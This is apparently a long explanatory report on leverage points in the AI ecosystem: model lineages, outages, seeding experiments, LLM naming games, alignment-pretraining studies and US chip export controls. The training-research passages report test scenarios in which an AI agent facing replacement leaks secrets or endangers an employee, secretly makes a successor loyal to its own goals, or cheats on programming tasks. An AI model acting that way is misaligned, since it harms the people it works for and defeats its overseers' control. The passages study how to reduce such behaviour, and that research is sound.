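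IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Only two of its 18 children had children of their own. Some lineages in the dataset were nearly 40 generations deep.

The study counted 191,072 fine-tuning links and 119,795,843 pairs of siblings, which are models fine-tuned from the same parent. The average fine-tuned model therefore has

2 × 119,795,843 ÷ 191,072 ≈ 1,254 siblings

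If every parent had ten children, each child would have nine siblings, so a few parents must have enormous families. Yet treating each parent's fraction of the children as its market share gives

10,000 × (2 × 119,795,843 + 191,072) ÷ 191,072² ≈ 66

About 152 equally popular parents would produce the same index, which is far below any threshold for concern. The true index is probably higher, because Laufer and colleagues could only use links that uploaders had recorded, and they counted a developer that released one model in five sizes as five separate parents.

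Counting a model's descendants also doesn't measure how many people use them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models two or more modifications away from their base received only 7% of downloads on Hugging Face. Many of the distant descendants in a large family tree may have hardly any users.

Laufer and colleagues found evidence that the maker of a popular base model cannot control the whole family of models derived from it through the licence. About 15% of derived models had a different licence from their parent, and most changes went from restrictive terms to more permissive ones, sometimes apparently in breach of the original licence. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a modified version to pass on the same agreement, but when descendants of Gemma models changed licence, they most often switched to licences without that condition.

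*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) described Hugging Face as a potentially influential "chokepoint" for AI policy. The website can remove a dangerous model, but anyone who has already downloaded a copy can upload it elsewhere within hours, so the website has the most leverage before a model has spread.

### Three failures

Accidents and attacks test these maps, because they remove or corrupt a node without anybody having to run an experiment.

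On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to computers running Windows. The file made CrowdStrike's software look for a twenty-first piece of information when it had only twenty, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment. Many computers crashed on every restart before they could download a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Ten days after the faulty update, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its usual number of Windows machines were back online.

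The CrowdStrike outage affected less than 1% of all Windows computers. A map based on that share would not have shown the danger, because CrowdStrike's customers included many organisations that other people depend on.

The cloud outage of 20 October 2025 began at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia. Two automated processes that maintained the internet address of a database service interfered with each other and left the address blank, so other programs could no longer find the database. Engineers restored the address in under three hours. But Amazon's system for starting new virtual servers relied on the same database and had built up a backlog, and full recovery took about 15 hours. Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about outages, received more than 17 million reports involving over 3,500 companies. The outage took down the AI search engine Perplexity, among other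 services.

Cloud computing has one of the lowest indices in the table, and Amazon's rivals were working normally that day. They were of little help, because most customers would have needed weeks or months to move their systems. When switching takes longer than the outage, customers wait, even in a market with several suppliers.

In December 2024, an attacker compromised Ultralytics, a popular free software package for recognising objects in images. The attacker exploited a weakness in the project's automated publishing process to release versions that secretly mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. The harmful code reached anyone who installed or updated the package while a bad version was available, including through other programs that depend on it. The first bad version was available for about half a day, and more appeared over the next few days before the maintainers regained control.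 The package had tens of millions of downloads in total, but there is no reliable count of the computers that ran the harmful code. People who had not updated were safe, and the rest first had to install a clean version.

### Stopping a system and steering it

CrowdStrike was a single point of failure for many airlines, but it could not have used its software to decide where their planes should fly. Its faulty file worked like Woodward's on/off switch, not his tuning dial. CrowdStrike could not easily reverse the failure, because the crash had cut off the usual route for corrections. Amazon's engineers had a similar problem for several hours. They could repair the database quickly, but the backlog its outage had created elsewhere took longer to clear.

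To steer a system rather than just stop it, the person at the node must be able to choose between several outcomes, see what happens and make corrections, and preferably affect some customers without affecting all of them. A cloud company can do some of this, since it can close one customer's account while serving the rest. The attacker who published the bad versions of Ultralytics could do more, because each version carried code of the attacker's choice to other people's computers. The maintainers sent out a repair by the same publishing route, so it is useful to defenders too.

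People can also steer a system somewhat through a node that isn't a point of failure. If a laboratory deleted its copy of a popular open model, the models derived from it would keep working. Yet the laboratory's choices before release, such as which data to train on, may have influenced all of them. After release, the laboratory can steer through the model only those people who choose to download a newer version.

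These cases support claim (b), that nobody can reliably steer the system from one node, more than they support claim (c), that all nodes matter about equally. A few nodes could stop a great deal of activity, while most could fail without anyone outside noticing. But a list of the nodes that could stop the most activity mainly identifies places that need backups. A regulator who wants to influence what AI does, not only whether it runs, also has to ask what decisions somebody at each node could make.

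### Reliance on the same few models

Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm for all decisions of a certain type, such as which job applicants to interview. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the research on it. In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker but leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, because everyone who uses the rule makes the same mistakes. Later work suggests a similar effect when organisations use different products built on the same foundation model or the same data.

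Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, one suitable applicant in 100,000 is rejected by all five. If they use the same algorithm and it gives each applicant the same answer every time, one in ten is rejected by all five. The total number of wrong rejections is the same in both cases, but when the employers share an algorithm, they all fall on the same people.

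That comparison is probably too favourable to the independent employers, since human interviewers share prejudices too. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture raises the risk of systemic exclusion, and conclude that it is less problematic than its critics suppose. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper, so the two sides of this disagreement overlap.

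Monoculture is also hard to measure. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that the result depends on which models and questions researchers include, and on how much agreement they would expect from independent models. For example, two models might each get 20 out of 100 questions wrong, including 10 that both get wrong. If all the questions are equally hard, we would expect independent models to share only four mistakes, so these two look more alike than expected. But suppose 40 of the questions are hard and all the mistakes occur there. Each model then fails on half of the hard questions, and we would expect independent models to share 10 mistakes, so the same answers show no sign of monoculture.

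If thousands of companies use one model through its developer's servers, a single correction or mistake can reach all of them. If they run their own copies, corrections and mistakes in later versions spread more slowly. Encouraging companies to use a variety of models would make simultaneous failures less likely, but it would also leave more models to inspect and repair.

Some measures reduce the danger while keeping the opportunity. After its failure in 2024, CrowdStrike began releasing this kind of file in stages, so that a fault would show up on a few machines before it reached the rest. Model developers can do the same with updates. A regulator could also require organisations such as hospitals to keep a second model ready and practise switching to it. That could cut the substitution time from months to hours without changing the first model's market share.

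## Controlled experiments on small pushes at chosen places

The CrowdStrike outage showed how much damage one faulty file could do, but there was no identical economy without the file for comparison. In a controlled experiment, researchers choose where to push, then compare the result with similar groups that they left alone or pushed somewhere else. If they assign the groups at random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the push. A map of who supplies whom cannot provide this evidence because it does not record what happens when somebody changes a node.

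### How many committed people it takes to change a convention

For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, every participant had a random partner, and both typed a name for the face in a picture. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Nobody knew the group's size or saw other pairs' choices. Every group soon settled on one name.

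The researchers then added confederates, who always used the same new name, whatever their partners did. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of members, an average of only 6% of the other participants were using the new name by the last round. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, most of the others adopted it, and in some groups all of them did. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. One pair of groups differed by a single confederate, and the new name caught on only in the group with the extra one.

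A simple model shows why such a small difference could matter. Suppose people remember their last twelve partners and use whichever name most of them used, so someone switches if at least seven used the new name. The chance of this is about 0.5% if 21% of the group uses the new name, and about 1.4% if 25% does. Each switch makes the new name more common, which makes further switches more likely. In the researchers' own model, with the memory length that best fitted the participants' choices, the tipping point for a large population was about 24%.

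Ten groups are a small sample, and the participants had no reason to care which name their group used. Centola and colleagues warned that 25% is not a universal threshold. Their model predicts a higher threshold when people have longer memories, and a slightly higher one when they prefer the established convention.

The experiment also doesn't show which members to choose. Centola and colleagues explained in their supplement that anyone in a group could meet anyone else, so no confederate had a better position than another. The experiment varied only the number of confederates, whereas control theorists look for the particular driver nodes that need a signal. It is evidence that a minority can steer one outcome, but that minority was a quarter of the system, not a single node.

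### Choosing who hears a message first

Other researchers have varied who receives the push. A seed is a person who starts the spread of a message or practice. The obvious seeds are the people with the most friends, but finding them means asking everyone in a village whom they know.

A cheaper method relies on the friendship paradox, the fact that people's friends have, on average, more friends than they do. Imagine five villagers, one of whom is friends with the other four, who know nobody else. A villager picked at random has 1.6 friends on average. If that villager names a friend at random, the friend has

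0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4 friends

on average, because four of the five villagers can only name the popular one.

Kim, Hwong and colleagues (2015), in *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change*, tested this method in 32 villages in Honduras with 5,773 people. They introduced two products, chlorine for purifying water and multivitamins, to about 5% of each village, called the seeds. For each product, they randomly assigned each village one of three kinds of seeds: random people, the people with the most ties, or friends named by random people. The seeds handed out tickets that other villagers could exchange for the product.

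Villagers redeemed 74.3% of the vitamin tickets where the seeds were nominated friends, 66.2% where they were random and 61.0% where they were the best-connected people. Redemption was therefore about 12% higher with nominated friends than with random seeds. The best-connected seeds did no better than random ones for either product. In the World Economic Forum's *How to use social networks to improve public health* (2015), Nicholas Christakis, one of the researchers, suggested that popular people tend to befriend one another, so a message given only to them may circulate in an "echo chamber". Hsiao and Christakis (2026) similarly found, after three further studies, that a preference for people with many ties may fail when those people cluster together.

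That result casts some doubt on choosing levers from a network map. Seeds chosen by their number of ties, the simplest centrality score, did no better than seeds chosen at random. But each method was tested in only nine villages per product, and nominated friends had an advantage only for the vitamins, not for the chlorine.

In *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, Airoldi and Christakis (2024) ran a much larger trial in 176 Honduran villages with 24,702 participants. Health workers visited selected households every month for 22 months to advise on pregnancy, birth and infant care. The researchers randomly assigned each village the share of households to visit, from none to all, and whether to choose them at random or by nomination. They then measured 117 kinds of knowledge, attitude and practice in everyone, including people no health worker had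 visited.

By choosing nominated friends, health workers could reach a given level of uptake across the whole village while visiting fewer households. The advantage was greatest when they visited a small or medium share of households, as expected, since both methods choose everyone when the share is 100%. Knowledge spread more easily than practices, and some effects reached the friends of a visited person's friends. The share of households needed also differed between outcomes, so even this one programme had no single tipping point.

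The visits significantly changed only 33 of the 117 outcomes in the households that received them, and had significant spillovers for 18. If the programme had done nothing, testing 117 outcomes at the usual 5% level would still produce about six apparent effects. The overall pattern is therefore unlikely to be luck, but a result for any one outcome could be. It is also unclear how far results from isolated villages apply to places where people hear competing messages every day.

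### A better list or more names

Choosing seeds well is worthwhile only if it achieves more than spending the same money on extra seeds. In the working paper *Just a Few Seeds More*, the economists Mohammad Akbarpour, Suraj Malladi and Amin Saberi argued that researchers have overestimated the value of network data. According to *Seeding with Costly Network Information* (2019), they proved that in a large enough network, the best possible *k* seeds do worse than *k* random seeds plus a few more. The number of extra seeds has to grow with the network, but it can grow as slowly as one likes.

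An invented village of 1,000 people illustrates their reasoning. Suppose a message passes along only some of the friendships, and these link part of the village into one cluster. A seed anywhere in the cluster reaches all of it, while a seed outside informs nobody else. The organisers have $2,000. Surveying all the friendships costs $1,500 and training each seed costs $250, so they can afford either the survey and two chosen seeds or eight random seeds.

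If the cluster contains a fraction *s* of the village, the expected number of people who hear the message from eight random seeds is

1,000*s* × [1 − (1 − *s*)⁸] + 8 × (1 − *s*)

The first term is the size of the cluster times the chance that at least one seed is in it, and the second is the number of seeds outside it. With the survey, the organisers put one seed in the cluster and the other outside, and reach 1,000*s* + 1 people.

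| Share of the village in the cluster | Survey and two chosen seeds | Eight random seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 501 | 502 |
| 20% | 201 | 173 |
| 5% | 51 | 24 |

The survey is a waste of money if the cluster is half the village, because eight random seeds will all fall outside it only once in 256 attempts. If the cluster is 5% of the village, they will all fall outside it about two times in three, and the survey more than doubles the expected number of people reached.

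Nomination could help in the middle row. If asking for friends' names raises each seed's chance of being in the cluster from 20% to 30%, and the extra visits leave enough money for seven seeds instead of eight, the expected reach is 188. That is a little over halfway from 173 to 201, without a survey. A partial survey is another option. *Seeding with Costly Network Information* calculates how many questions organisers would need to ask about who influences whom to match what they could efficiently achieve with a complete map. In its simulations, network information helped less with ten seeds than with two.

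The proof concerns average results over randomly generated networks, and it applies only if the message reaches a substantial share of the network. These limits correspond to the bottom row of the table. The invented example is also limited because it assumes that hearing something once is enough. People may learn about a vitamin from one friend but change how they look after a newborn only after several friends have done so. In that case, scattered random seeds could fail where the same number placed close together would succeed.

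The dispute matters for plans to spread good practice in AI. Someone who wants thousands of small software firms to adopt a safer way of testing AI agents might do better to train more firms than to study which ones the others copy. But the argument works only if one well-placed seed is a fairly good substitute for another. ASML is the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, so recruiting a few more firms at random could not make up for its loss.

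### Committed minorities among language models

AI agents now deal with one another as well as with people. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) repeated the naming experiment with AI agents, usually in groups of 24 that all ran the same language model. In each round, two random agents each chose a letter from a list, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each agent had a record of its last few rounds, but its instructions did not mention a wider population. The researchers tested three versions of Meta's Llama and one of Anthropic's Claude.

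Populations of all four models settled on a shared letter, but individual agents' preferences alone did not determine which letter won. In one test, Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose between Q and M almost equally, with 50.8% choosing M. By the third round M's share was 56.3%, and later rounds widened the gap. The agents had reacted differently to mirror-image histories. After choosing M and meeting Q, then choosing Q and meeting M, an agent chose M again 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing a single agent with no history would have missed this bias, which decided the letter the population settled on.

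Ashery and colleagues then took populations that had already agreed on a letter and added committed agents that always chose the other one. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population already used. With one model, a single committed agent out of 48 was enough to overturn the weaker letter, while another model required a majority, 16 out of 24. Llama 3.1 populations that started on their weaker letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

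The same small push can therefore be decisive or useless, depending on which way the system already leans. For the same reason, the human figure of 25% is a poor guide to AI agents. A company could test its own agents, but it would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model.

A published critique claimed that these results could not be distinguished from data leakage, in which models repeat what they read about naming games in training. Ashery and colleagues answered it in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), while agreeing that more work was needed. Leakage could explain why agents quickly agree on something, but it is harder to see how it would produce thresholds of 2% and 67%, since the theories the models might have read mostly predict 10% to 40%. The setting is a more serious limitation, because the agents chose meaningless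 letters, met at random and all ran the same model. Agents from rival companies would run different models and have real interests at stake.

### A small share of the training text

Researchers can also push a model before anyone uses it. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Some developers then add midtraining, a shorter stage with higher-quality text. Post-training then teaches the model to hold conversations, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Some pretraining text discusses AI, often as a danger, and some researchers worry that a model may learn to behave as this text describes.

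Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a small, 6.9-billion-parameter model. The first learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from web text with most discussion of AI removed, which meant replacing about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news articles and science fiction, in which AI systems faced temptations. The AI systems misbehaved in one model's documents and behaved well in the other's.

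They then asked each model thousands of two-choice questions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' stated goals or, secretly, to the model's own goals. The questions were split into two sets. The artificial documents covered scenarios like those in the first set but not those in the second, which came from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the worse action before post-training.

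| Training text | Scenarios like those in the documents | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| 1% about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| 1% about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding 1% of good examples lowered the rate by 36 percentage points on the first set of questions and 34 on the second. Removing nine times as much text lowered it by only 14 and 18 points. Adding bad examples did little, perhaps because ordinary text already contained plenty of them. The textbook questions help rule out the possibility that the documents about well-behaved AI were little more than practice for the test.

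All four models then had identical post-training on about two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary pretraining chose the worse action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The gap had narrowed from 36 percentage points to 25. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI ended up better than the one with ordinary pretraining, so the direction of a push early in training does not reliably predict its eventual effect.

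Timing also affected the leverage. Tice and colleagues added the good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining and midtraining, using about 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 5.5 billion. After post-training, this model chose the worse action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on good examples throughout. A developer could get nearly the same result with about a tenth of the documents, and without training a new model from the start. Models trained on the good examples scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average in tests of general ability.

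These models were far weaker than commercial ones, and the researchers could afford to train each version only once. They tested which action a model chose in short questions, but not how it acted on long tasks with tools. Their post-training also left out reinforcement learning, which leading laboratories now use heavily.

### What survives later training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested whether the effect would survive that stage. Researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models, and trained copies of it on 340 million tokens of the same artificial documents. One copy's documents described well-behaved AI, another's described badly behaved AI, and a third copy skipped this step. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems, without any safety training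 that might have hidden the difference.

On the original two-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. That order mostly disappeared in more realistic conversations, where both models trained on the documents did as well as the third or better, whether the AI in their documents behaved well or badly. One possible explanation is that both sets of documents made AI misbehaviour more salient. In tasks where the models acted as agents, such as programming problems that they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

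This is the closest thing to a replication, and it reproduced the effect only in situations close to the training text, not in the ones that matter most. The method could still be useful, since OpenAI used less text, added it only after pretraining and tried only one kind of document. But the result is a good reason not to treat the fall from 45% to 9% as an estimate of the method's effect on a commercial model.

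A related method has had better results. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents explaining the principles a developer wants its model to follow and the reasons for them, then fine-tuned the models on conversations that put those principles into practice. They tested the models in a simulated office, where an AI agent managing email discovers that the company may replace it and can prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. One 32-billion-parameter model misbehaved in 68% of runs before this training and 5% after it, and another went from 54% to 7%. Training on only the documents or only the conversations left the rates much higher.

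An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests why the combination works. They gave two copies of a model different documents about certain cheese preferences. The first copy's documents explained the preferences by affordability, and the second's by a liking for American things. Both copies then learned from the same conversations about cheese. After that training, the first tended to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second expressed more pro-American political opinions. The documents, much like the "structural amplifiers" that Paz hoped to find in universities, had changed what each copy learned from those conversations.

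This lever also weakens as other training grows. The documents contained only 41 million tokens and reduced the number of example conversations needed by a factor of 10 to 60. But when the researchers fine-tuned one model on up to 80,000 examples that included written reasoning, it did equally well with or without the documents. By then, both versions misbehaved so rarely that detecting any difference between them would have required a harder test.

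Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* adapted the method to Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model. Fine-tuning on example conversations improved behaviour in all four safety tests, and midtraining on documents improved it in most of them. Getting midtraining to work at all took many weeks, partly because early attempts badly damaged the model's abilities. Some models could list the desired traits but did not act on them in conversation. Forrester's warning about pushing a lever the wrong way applies to individual models too. In another early attempt, examples that taught the model to ask for clarification of vague requests led it to ask even about "What is 1+1?".

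Further training can also bring back the effect of an earlier push. In a LessWrong summary of *Alignment Pretraining*, one of the researchers reported that harmless fine-tuning after post-training moved models back towards the behaviour they had learned in pretraining. Models pretrained on text about well-behaved AI improved, while those pretrained on negative material got worse. This could be important for base models with many derivatives, because the people who adapt them rarely repeat the original developer's safety training. However, the same group found that good examples in pretraining did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly harmful material, such as insecure code, begins to behave badly in general.

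Forecasters at the AI Futures Project considered pretraining "a minority influence" on a model's alignment and expected post-training to matter much more. The OpenAI result supports this view for models that go through a lot of reinforcement learning. Pretraining could still offer high leverage if it takes only a few hundred million tokens of artificial text, a tiny part of the text a large model is trained on. It is uncertain how much of the benefit remains in the finished model.

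### From separate groups to one industry

The members of these experimental systems had little reason to resist the pushes. In the naming games, participants earned the same amount whichever name won, and the confederates never ran out of money. By contrast, an AI laboratory that adopts a safer but slower practice may lose customers to laboratories that don't.

A small change to the game shows how much this matters. Suppose two companies that both follow the old practice each gain 1, two that both follow the new practice each gain *b*, and companies that fail to match gain nothing. If a fraction *p* of its partners has adopted the new practice, a company does better by switching when

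*p* × *b* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1 ÷ (1 + *b*)

If both practices are equally profitable, the company switches once half of its partners have. If the new practice is half as profitable as the old one, the company waits until two-thirds have switched, and if the new practice is twice as profitable, one-third is enough. A subsidy or legal duty that changes *b* might therefore achieve more than recruiting another committed company. The naming experiments could not test this, because *b* was always 1.

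Competition also makes an experiment harder to interpret. The Honduran villages were isolated enough that advice given in one was unlikely to affect another, so the untreated villages showed what would have happened without it. AI companies, however, share customers, staff and suppliers. Suppose ten companies have 100 customers each, and an experimenter randomly chooses five to carry out slow safety reviews. If each of the five loses ten customers to the other five, the reviewed companies end up with 90 customers each and the rest with 110. Comparing the two groups would overstate the loss as 20 customers per reviewed company, because the difference includes the ten customers that each of the other companies gained. If all ten had to carry out reviews, customers would have no faster company to move to, and the loss might be zero.

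Researchers can sometimes avoid this by assigning whole markets to different treatments, as Airoldi and Christakis did with villages. That could work for local matters, such as how hospitals in different regions use a diagnostic tool, but it can't work for advanced chips or frontier models, because the whole world shares one market for them. Adaptations that could undo a lever's effect in that market, such as building a factory or training engineers to manage with fewer chips, also take years. The longest of these experiments followed its villages for about two years.

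## Chip export controls as a test of one chokepoint

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. This is the largest attempt to change the AI ecosystem through one node, and it has gone on long enough for smugglers, engineers and the Chinese state to respond. People who agree on most of the facts still disagree about whether the controls have worked, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

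### Why governments chose compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full statement of the case for governing AI through its chips. Anyone who obtains data, an algorithm or a trained model can copy it almost for free, but chips are different in four ways. They are detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of them in a data centre that draws a lot of power. They are excludable, because a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold. They are quantifiable, so officials can set numerical limits. And their supply is concentrated, as the market shares of ASML, TSMC and Nvidia show.

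Sastry and colleagues did not prescribe a policy, and several of their ideas have little to do with denying anyone chips. An international chip registry, for example, would let governments see who can train large models. They also listed ways control of compute could fail, including better algorithms, dangerous models that need little computing power, and buyers' incentives for "diversion, evasion, circumvention, and decoupling". When they published, the American controls were sixteen months old and some of these problems had already appeared.

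The United States restricts China's access to two points in the supply chain, chips and the tools used to make them. Withholding chips limits what Chinese companies can train now, while withholding tools limits how soon Chinese factories can replace the missing chips. The tool controls are therefore meant to weaken the balancing loop that would otherwise undo the chip controls. They depend on foreign cooperation because ASML is Dutch and other important toolmakers are Japanese. American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, notes that the United States has worked with both countries on these restrictions since 2022.

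### Four years of changing thresholds

The rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can perform each second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, released its first broad restrictions on chip exports to China on 7 October 2022. They covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, which were nearly the same as its best chips except that they exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. In October 2023 the bureau removed the speed condition and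 added lower TPP limits for chips with high performance per unit of area. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 is just below one of the new limits, 2,400.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | Legal until the October 2023 rule took effect |
| H20 | 2,368 | Legal until April 2025, then only with a licence |
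| H200 | About 15,800 | Licences normally refused until January 2026, then decided case by case |
| B200 | About 36,000 | Licences normally refused |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chip-making tools in December 2024. Two more rules followed in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. One, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required licences worldwide and would have limited most countries to roughly 50,000 H100s' worth of chips up to 2027. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. A few days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

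The other January rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) required foundries to presume that any chip made with an advanced process was a restricted AI chip unless there was good evidence otherwise, such as a trusted packaging company's confirmation that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. TSMC had made a large number of AI processors for an intermediary without knowing they were for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

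The policy then changed direction several times. In April 2025 the administration required licences for the H20, in July it said it would grant them, and in August it agreed to take 15% of the revenue. In September it extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended that extension until 9 November 2026, with the option of a further delay.

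The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) reports that President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in exchange for a payment to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the change formal on 15 January 2026. Officials would now review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Exporters had to certify that China would get no more than half as many units of a product as American customers. The H200 has the same TPP as the H800, which the bureau blocked in 2023, and more memory.

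The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) revealed that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and that the bureau had approved more than 879,000. Few of the approved chips seem to have arrived. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that a Commerce official described shipments in July 2026 as very few, and that Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s.

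The latest change, on 19 November 2026, tightened the controls. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know, or should know, that chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese companies access to a combined TPP of more than 12 million, the equivalent of about 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule. Days later, the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and six affiliates over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Megaspeed*, 2026).

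### What outsiders have measured

China has far less AI computing power than the United States. A 2025 Epoch AI survey of about 500 AI supercomputers found 75% of their combined performance in the United States and 15% in China. But the survey covered perhaps 10% to 20% of the world total, and Chinese owners had good reason to keep their machines out of it.

Counting machines by location also misses the computing capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, thinks remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Renting would then add a third to Chinese companies' domestic capacity in 2026 and a half in 2027.

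Estimates of China's chip production differ a lot. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main model, the 910C, in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. A 910C has about four-fifths of the H200's TPP on paper, so 600,000 would equal about 480,000 H200s. The chips the bureau approved for sale would have had nearly twice the raw computing power of that Huawei output, which is reason to doubt that domestic production had made the controls irrelevant.

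Smuggled chips are harder to count. The Center for a New American Security, another US think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its central figure. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that in March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including its co-founder, with a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. If the charges are true, a scheme of that size makes the lowest estimates hard to believe.

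The gap in model capability comes closest to what policymakers care about. Epoch AI measured how long Chinese models took to match each score that American models reached on its Capabilities Index. Since 2023 the delay had averaged seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. In 2026 Epoch AI also put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, some months behind the best models of any kind. This is a different comparison, because a Chinese company can keep its best model private and an American one can publish its weights. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put leading Chinese models some months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The gap on cyber tasks can be smaller or larger than the gap in other fields.

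None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the controls. A gap of a few months is also compatible with a large shortage of chips, because the frontier moves so fast. If two developers improve at the same steady rate and one has less computing power, it trails by

delay in years = ln(ratio of their computing power) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective computing power)

If leading developers use four times as much computing power each year and better algorithms triple what they get from it, their effective computing power grows twelvefold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would be 11 months behind, one with a fifth 8 months, and one with half about 3 months. A seven-month gap would mean having a little under a quarter of the leader's computing power. But a difference in talent or data could produce the same gap, and copying from American models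 could hide a larger one.

### How buyers, engineers and governments responded

The quickest response was to buy early. In August 2023, when the A800 was still legal, the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, mostly for delivery the following year. Chip makers also stocked up on tools. According to the investment news service GuruFocus, a House committee found that Chinese firms bought $38 billion of advanced chip-making equipment in one year. The five largest toolmakers' sales to China were up 66% from 2022, partly because Dutch and Japanese rules allowed sales that American rules did not. Because these machines can make new chips for years, stockpiling them does more than stockpiling chips, which only postpones a shortage.

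Some of the early purchases probably helped with the best-known example of adaptation. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly two months. The training run would have cost under $6 million at rental prices, excluding research and failed experiments. Its engineers worked around the H800's slow connections and did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. The result was impressive, but DeepSeek achieved it on chips that Nvidia had sold legally in the year between the first two rules, so it is evidence of what that loophole allowed as well as of how engineers can adapt to a shortage.

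Whether more efficient training defeats the controls depends on their aim. DeepSeek published its methods, so an American laboratory with ten times as many chips could use them too and still have ten times the effective computing power. A government that wants to stay ahead may therefore lose little. But efficiency improvements weaken controls meant to keep a rival from ever reaching a particular dangerous capability, because each improvement, whoever makes it, reduces the number of chips needed.

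Domestic substitution is slower because Huawei needs advanced factories and high-bandwidth memory as well as good designs, and the controls restrict inputs to both the factories and the memory. Beijing has also used the American restrictions to create customers for Chinese chips. When Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 in 2025, Chinese regulators questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. So removing a control doesn't necessarily return the market to its earlier state, because the target country may no longer want to depend on the supplier.

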